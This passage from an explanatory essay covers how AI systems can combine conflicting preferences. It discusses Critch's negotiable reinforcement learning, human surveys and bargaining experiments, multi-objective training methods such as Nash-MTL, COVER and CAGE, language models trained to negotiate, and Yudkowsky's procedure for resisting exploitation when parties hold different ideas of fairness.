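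*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example with the robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. As before, each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Now Alice believes there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to a certain half, which they value at 20.

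A robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below one third of the total, the robot gives Bob the cake whatever its colour, and if her weight is above two thirds, it gives Alice the cake. Between those limits it always cuts the cake in half. At each limit two of these choices tie, but even if the robot uses the colour to choose between them, either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

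Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy has to shift the weights as evidence comes in. At each step, the system chooses the action that maximizes

*w*ₐ × *P*ₐ × *E*ₐ + *w*ᵦ × *P*ᵦ × *E*ᵦ.

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the starting weights. *P*ₐ is the probability A's original beliefs gave to everything the system has since observed, taking its own actions as given. *E*ₐ is the utility A would expect from the action after updating on the same observations. *P*ᵦ and *E*ᵦ are the same quantities for B.

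For example, suppose A and B start with equal weights, A forecasts rain with 90% probability, and B forecasts it with 10%. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it stays dry, their weights become equal again. In the cake example, Alice's weight is also nine times Bob's after the robot sees red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for an even split and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

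The proof uses the geometric result that every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum. The sum here adds each party's expected utility for a whole policy, calculated from that party's own beliefs. Critch treats the weights as the probabilities of a hidden coin toss that decides which party, A or B, has both the true beliefs and the right goals to pursue. A policy is efficient for A and B exactly when, for some starting weights, it is optimal for a single agent who doesn't know how the coin landed. When it rains, this agent updates by Bayes' rule and becomes more confident in A's beliefs, and therefore in A's goals.

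If A and B share the same beliefs, *P*ₐ always equals *P*ᵦ. The weights then keep their original ratio, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum. If they disagree, the system can still follow a consistent plan, as a single rational agent would, but it resembles a strange agent that treats rain as evidence about what is worth wanting. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel she was finding answers to moral questions by observing the world.

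The shift can be drastic even when the parties disagree only slightly. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and A always gives it a probability of 60% while B always gives it 50%. After 100 observations in which it happens 60 times, A's weight is about seven times B's. After 1,000 with the same frequency, it is more than 500 million times B's. B has lost almost all influence over the system because of a modest error, even on questions unrelated to the forecasts.

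### Upholding the bet

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Even a policy that ignores B can be Pareto optimal, so the parties still need something like the Nash rule to choose among Pareto optimal policies. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. In practice, Alice might trade some of her weight for Bob's information, and either party might misstate its beliefs to get a better deal.

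Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system of this kind and tested it in a simulated grid. One party, A, wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other, B, wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of going wrong.

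When the moves were reliable, the system first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised A's weight relative to B's by a quarter, because A had given success a probability of 100% and B 80%. After eight successes, A's relative weight had grown about sixfold, and the system turned towards goal 1. On slippery ground, the first move failed. A had thought this impossible, so A's weight fell to zero and the system went to goal 2.

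Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulated runs from each point on the route to estimate how the losing party would judge its prospects. B's expected reward stayed high until the system turned away from goal 2, then fell sharply. A's collapsed after the first slip. They point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The test shows that the mathematics works in a simple world where the parties are fixed models that can't object, so it provides no evidence about whether people would accept the result.

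Critch and Russell likewise note that such bets could make negotiations more successful only if the parties still uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Bob expected 27 when he agreed to the cake bet, and he expects nothing once the cake turns out red. If he can still insist on half, Alice has given up her claim to a green cake for nothing. The system therefore needs the same kind of commitment as after a coin toss. This commitment may be harder to secure, because Bob can say he made an honest mistake, whereas someone who loses a coin toss knew the odds.

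### Should a system accept bets based on contradictory beliefs?

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but they can't both be right about the cake. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argued that it gives a group much less reason to act than agreement based on shared beliefs.

The cake example supports him. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40, or 20 each. If Alice and Bob both gave red a probability *q*, she would expect 30*q* from the bet and he would expect 30 × (1 − *q*). At least one of them would then expect 15 or less, so no single belief makes the bet better than an even split for both. Suppose the robot has learned that the baker chose the colour by tossing a fair coin. It would then estimate each party's expected utility as 15 from the bet and 20 from sharing. If it carried out their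 unanimous request to bet, it would be doing something it expects to make both of them worse off.

In that case, the robot should tell them what it knows. If they believe it, they will call off the bet. If they don't, a designer could have the system act on a deal only if there is at least one set of probabilities under which the deal benefits everyone. The cake bet fails this requirement, but the plan to give medicine to the party it suits meets it, because both parties benefit when they agree that the test could go either way. Under this requirement, the system will sometimes refuse what all its users want.

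The best argument for allowing the bets is that the parties may not share a system otherwise. Critch and Russell worry that nations might build rival military AI systems if they can't agree on a joint one. If conflicting forecasts make a joint system attractive to both, losing some utility to a bad bet could be much better than an arms race. But the same bet could later leave one nation with almost no influence and a strong reason to withdraw. Limiting how far the weights can shift would reduce this danger. Both nations would expect to gain less when they signed, but the loser would have more reason to stay.

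## Tests with people and with trained models

The case for each rule has rested so far on axioms and on examples chosen to make a point. Researchers have also tested which compromises people endorse and what happens when engineers build a rule into an AI system's training.

### What people call the best compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared adding utilities with multiplying them. In an online survey, adults in the United States judged computer-generated cases. Each case had three groups of equal size and three proposals from a health department. In the example below, the numbers are dollars off the average cost of a medical visit. Other versions used days of waiting, minutes of travel or years of life.

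| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the savings selects proposal two, and multiplying them selects proposal three. Participants picked the proposal they thought was the "best compromise". Some saw a bar chart in which each proposal's total area matched the sum of its savings, some saw boxes whose volume matched the product, some saw both charts, and some saw only the numbers. The next table shows what they picked when the two rules disagreed, with 216 answers in each row.

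| Visual aid | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% | 29% |

Random guessing would pick each proposal a third of the time, so the product won easily in every group. Support for it was highest among people who saw only the area chart, even though that chart makes the sum's choice look biggest. Answers given without a chart are less reliable. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of people without a chart picked it, compared with 64% to 76% of people with one, so many people without a chart were probably struggling with the numbers.

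These cases used only the values 1, 51 and 101. With equal groups, the sum and the product can then strictly disagree only as they do in the example. When they do, the product's choice gives everyone 51, so a participant who simply liked equality would also have chosen it. Moore and colleagues therefore ran a second set of cases with values anywhere from 1 to 101, and found the same trend. They also compared the product with two rules that favour equality more directly. One helps the worst-off group as much as possible, and the other adds up the benefits but subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's choice to that of either rule, however large the penalty, except at two settings where the penalized sum and the product never disagreed. A simple taste for equality therefore can't explain all the results.

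A better utilitarian reply is that the participants saw dollars and years instead of utilities. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, adding up utilities can also select proposal three. With logarithmic utility, for example, the sum always ranks proposals the same way as the product, and proposal three wins by about 11.8 to 9.2. The survey is good evidence that people don't want a system to add up dollars or days, but it doesn't test whether they would object to adding up utilities. Participants were also asked for a compromise, which may have steered them away from a proposal that leaves one group with almost nothing.

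Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite fit the same pattern. Ken Binmore and colleagues found it harder to push people towards the outcome with the largest sum. In studies by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, people preferred the largest total to the distribution best for the worst-off. The product lies between these two rules because it gives up some of the total for equality, but not as much as possible.

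The choice between the sum and the product may rarely matter in practice. The two gave different answers in 17% of the cases with values from 1 to 101, but much less often when Moore and colleagues applied them to three existing datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas with the values for and against each action, they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. In the Moral Machine data, which concern how a self-driving car should behave in a crash, they differed in 0.7% of cases. These figures depend heavily on how one turns the data into utilities, so Moore and colleagues treat them as rough estimates.

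They also gave the survey to language models. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in the cases with only three possible values where both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 picked that proposal more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. It did better on the more varied cases. Smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems would choose.

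### Bargaining in the laboratory

The survey's participants had nothing at stake. In 1974 the psychologist Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen, co-inventor of the consistent value, tested Nash's axioms by having pairs of people bargain for real money. Pairs dividing a dollar split it equally, even when one person could receive at most 60 cents. This fits Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the limit rules out only divisions they weren't going to choose. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the limit would have reduced that person's share to 37.5 cents.

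In another version, two people divided chips that were worth twice as much money to one as to the other. If their utility is linear in money, any symmetric and efficient rule that ignores the units of utility gives each person half the chips. But people equalized the money, so the person whose chips were worth less got two thirds of them.

In 1979, Roth and Michael Malouf removed the need for the assumption about money by having people bargain over lottery tickets. A player's share of the tickets was his chance of winning a prize, so his expected utility rose in proportion to his share whatever his attitude to risk. When players knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets roughly equally, as the Nash rule predicts. When they knew both prizes, their agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, which gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize.

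People compare their gains when they have a common measure, and they see the comparison as relevant to fairness. This counts against using the Nash rule for people whose gains are easy to compare. It is much less of a problem for moral theories or AI systems with unrelated goals, because there may be nothing like money to equalize.

The economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen similarly tested the Shapley value by asking impartial observers to divide money among people who could earn different amounts in different groups. A mixture of equal division and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. In the bakery example, an even mixture would give the oven's owner 40 and each baker 25, instead of the Shapley value's 50 and 20.

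Such a mixture satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except the one about null players, because someone who contributes nothing still gets part of the equal share. The experiment is some evidence that people think contributions should matter, but not exclusively. An AI system that divided resources strictly by Shapley value would probably strike many people as too harsh on those who can't contribute.

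### Gradients as parties to a bargain

Developers often train a model on several objectives at once, such as accuracy, brevity and clarity. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would improve that objective fastest, and these gradients usually differ. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, which amounts to maximizing the sum of the objectives.

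Nash-MTL, a multi-task learning method that Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose each training step. Each objective is a party, and its utility is how much the step improves it. The feasible set contains every step up to a fixed length, and the fallback is to leave the parameters unchanged. The method takes the step with the largest product of improvements.

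Suppose accuracy improves by 10 for each unit that the parameters move east, clarity improves by 1 for each unit they move north, and a step can be at most one unit long. A step along the sum of the gradients goes almost due east, improving accuracy by 9.95 and clarity by 0.10. The Nash step goes exactly north-east, improving accuracy by 7.07 and clarity by 0.71. Measuring accuracy on a different scale would change the direction of the summed-gradient step, but not of the Nash step. This is the same problem as the earlier quarter-circle bargain, except that one party's utility is in larger units.

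In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared Nash-MTL with eight other methods of combining objectives. In their main test, they trained small language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. They looked for interference, which they define as a marked fall in one objective from its peak while another improves.

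On two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from its peak. So did nearly every other method, including a plain weighted sum, which lost 14 points on one version and 16 on the other. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, the weighted sum lost 20 points while Nash-MTL improved all three objectives. But six of the other established methods also improved all three, and most of them are not based on bargaining. These comparisons come from single training runs, so they give little reason to prefer Nash-MTL to other methods that adjust the weights during training.

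The objectives did conflict, since Lu and Jiang's Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone but only 35.9% when trained on the sum of all three objectives. In theory, Nash-MTL should prevent such losses, because each step uses the current model as the fallback and no objective may end up worse than it was there. This protection holds only for very small steps and exact gradients. In practice, developers estimate the gradients from a sample of the model's answers, and an improvement on that sample may not carry over to new problems.

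Lu and Jiang explain interference using covariance. In a small training step, an objective improves if answers with high combined scores also tend to score well on that objective. Suppose a model often gives either a short wrong answer or a long correct one. If brevity counts for more in the combined score than correctness, each step makes the wrong answer more likely. Covariance explained why helpfulness declined in one of their tests, but not why mathematical accuracy dropped, since accuracy almost never had a negative covariance with the combined score. The result describes one step at a time, so it can't predict where a long training run will end.

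The COVER method raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target tested for accuracy, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, though brevity got somewhat worse. By then, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. The developer has to choose the target, and so still has to decide how much priority to give each objective.

Another method in the comparison, PAMA, shows how much results can depend on the task. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) reported that their method consistently beat its rivals at balancing goals such as positive sentiment and length, but it failed to learn in Lu and Jiang's mathematics tests. One possible reason is that PAMA ignores an objective's negative signals and then combines the rest so that the weakest one dominates. An answer that is better than usual on two objectives but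 worse on the third may therefore produce no learning signal. This is much like giving each objective a veto, which protects them all from losses but can also prevent progress.

Even if Nash-MTL clearly outperformed other methods, that would be weak evidence about bargains between people, who can lie, make threats, refuse to take part or dispute the fallback. None of this happens when the rule combines gradients, and in these tests the same researchers chose all the objectives. The experiments show that engineers can apply the Nash rule to a model with more than a billion parameters. They don't test the rule's independence of units, because Lu and Jiang scored every objective on a scale from 0 to 1.

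### Language models that negotiate

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find compromises through conversation, without giving it a bargaining rule. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to minimize costs and one that wants to maximize quality. Two copies of the model Qwen3-14B took on the personas and talked for up to seven rounds. A second language model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan and scored the result from 0 to 5, with 0 for failed negotiations. Training then made the kind of dialogue that led to high scores more likely.

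In one dilemma, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed that the therapist guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. The untrained model suggested an anonymous process run by a legal intermediary, which the judge considered impractical.

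During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. A different judge model then compared the trained model's solutions with those of the original model and with those of a version trained on the same goal without negotiation:

| Comparison | Win rate for resolving conflicts |
|---|---|
| Negotiation training against the original model | 63% |
| Training without negotiation against the original model | 42% |
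| Negotiation training against training without it | 73% |

These figures are for answers generated with some randomness. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the model trained with negotiation won 57% of comparisons with the original model.

This is promising for people who favour negotiated norms over formulas, because training helped the model find concrete compromises. But the experiment didn't test whether those compromises were fair. The score measured "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than how much each persona got of what it wanted. Any failure to agree scored zero, so the training may also have rewarded giving in too quickly. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement could mean premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well solutions satisfy both sides. Giving each persona a utility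 function would make this possible. Researchers could then check how close the agreements were to the Pareto frontier, and whether they resembled the Nash solution or favoured whichever persona was more stubborn.

### Objectives that pay for influence

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAGE, a method that steers a model while it writes, without changing its parameters. CAGE treats objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness as clients who share one contractor, the model. Before the model chooses each word, or part of a word, every objective offers a numerical incentive for each of the most likely candidates. The model shifts probability towards candidates with larger total incentives, while staying fairly close to its usual behaviour. An algorithm adjusts the offers in search of an equilibrium, where no objective can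 do better by changing its own offers.

CAGE uses a game between separate players, with no binding agreement or bargaining solution. The user sets a weight for each objective in advance, which limits how much that objective can offer. Chen and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the objectives, minus penalties for departing from the model's usual behaviour. Like Harsanyi's theorem, CAGE leaves the choice of weights to the user.

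With the early open model Alpaca-7B, CAGE reached a much wider range of good trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than three earlier methods. It scored 261 for the area these trade-offs covered, compared with 114 for the best rival. But the same two reward models both guided and graded the answers, so the result could partly reflect those models' mistakes. When a test added humour as a third objective, CAGE's advantage was small, 7.26 against 7.17, and it did worse than its rival at trading off harmlessness against humour. These results suggest that payments can be useful for steering a model, but they don't show how much influence each objective should have.

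### When the parties disagree about fairness

Suppose each party is willing to be fair, but A believes in the Nash rule and B believes in the egalitarian rule. In the running example, A would propose policy Q, worth (7, 5), and B would propose the lottery worth (5.25, 5.25). If both insist, they get the fallback of (0, 0). If A always gives way to other people's ideas of fairness, anyone can exploit A by claiming to hold one that favors them.

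Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed a way for players to cooperate when they disagree about what is fair. His post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), describes two players who would get (12, 12) with full cooperation and (8, 8) with none. The first player thinks (12, 12) is fair, but the second thinks it favours the first and wants (11, 13). Yudkowsky advises the first player to refuse (11, 13) but be willing to accept something like (10, 11). Both players then get less than they would have under (12, 12), so neither gains by claiming an unusual idea of fairness, but both still do better than they would without a deal.

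To find such a deal, each player can list acceptable outcomes, starting with the one that seems fairest. Each later outcome is less fair to that player and worse for the other player. Yudkowsky gives the example (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Unless a player has an extreme idea of fairness, the two lists should meet before the players reach the fallback.

You can get much the same effect by accepting an unfair offer only some of the time. Shlomi, a commenter on the same forum, imagines a deal that should give both sides $10. If the other side offers you $4 and keeps $15, you should accept with a probability just below two thirds, so that they expect less than $10. In the running example, A could accept B's lottery just under 95% of the time. Each would then expect slightly less than 5, so B would do no better than under the Nash rule. If A offered Q instead, B could accept it just under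 75% of the time, so that A expected slightly less than 5.25. B would then expect only about 3.75.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader, Stuart, suggested giving each party what the other considers fair for it. Here A would get 5.25 and B would get 5, which is better for both than either result of random acceptance. But B would get 5 however little it thought A deserved, so it could deprive A of almost everything without losing anything itself, perhaps out of spite or by mistake. Yudkowsky's procedure penalises each step towards a greedier demand. Other commenters suggested that the penalty could be very small if the parties trusted each other, which would bring the result close to Stuart's.

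The main strength of Yudkowsky's procedure is that you don't have to work out whether the other party is sincere, because you respond the same way to honest and dishonest disagreement. It still requires each party to start with a definite idea of fairness and to know enough about the other's utility function to set the penalty. You also have to consider the other party's alternatives, because if a buyer can get the same reduced deal from several sellers, each seller's penalty achieves nothing. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post, extends the approach to larger groups by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

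### Learners with different welfare functions

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train AI systems separately to follow different rules. One of its games is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players benefit only if they choose the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky.

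| Joint choice | First player | Second player | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian would choose Bach, an egalitarian limited to one of the two concerts would choose Stravinsky, and the Nash rule selects the coin toss. A learner trained on any of these rules can cooperate with a copy of itself. But if one learner always chooses Bach and the other always chooses Stravinsky, both get nothing.

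Such rules can at least exclude unreasonable demands. If the players could have payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11), no impartial rule would select (1, 11), even though it is on the Pareto frontier. Cases like the concert game are difficult because each player can defend its favourite outcome with a respectable principle.

Stastny and colleagues ran experiments with two kinds of learner. One takes into account how its actions affect what the other player learns. The other follows a version of tit-for-tat, in which it cooperates according to a chosen rule and punishes departures from that rule. Both kinds often failed to cooperate in games like this one. Cooperation increased significantly when the researchers gave the tit-for-tat learners a set of acceptable rules and had them look for one they shared.

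Players can exploit this flexibility. If the first player accepts either concert and the second accepts only Stravinsky, they will always go to Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 instead of 4. Each player therefore has a reason to accept only its favourite concert, which brings back the original failure. Stastny and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid some trade-off between cooperating with many kinds of partner and resisting exploitation.

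Yudkowsky's procedure would limit the damage but leave both players much worse off than if they always went to Stravinsky. If the first player thinks Bach is fair, it could agree to Stravinsky slightly less than half the time. Each player would then expect just under 1, which is better than nothing but less than the second player would get from Bach.

The learners in these experiments were simple tables and neural networks in small games, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be for current AI systems. Anantaprayoon and colleagues' negotiators don't show its size either, because they are copies of one model with the same training, and their personas disagree about what to do in a dilemma, not about how to divide the gains from a deal. A more direct test would have different companies' models bargain after each had learned a different rule, and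 compare how often they reached a deal with and without penalties for unfair offers.

### Testing the Shapley value as a rule for preferences

None of the experiments with trained models uses the Shapley value to combine conflicting preferences. The language-model applications described earlier use it to assign credit to data sources or candidate answers, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues mention it as a possible way to assign credit to individual turns in a negotiation.

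To test the Shapley value as a rule for combining preferences in a deployed system, researchers would need users who could pay one another and a credible estimate of what each group of users could obtain without the rest. They could start with a model that a few companies build and share. Each coalition's worth could be the value of the best system its members could afford without the others. The companies could then choose the policy with the largest total value, use payments to give each company its Shapley share, and compare the result with an equal split. Researchers would learn the most from whether any companies wanted to leave.
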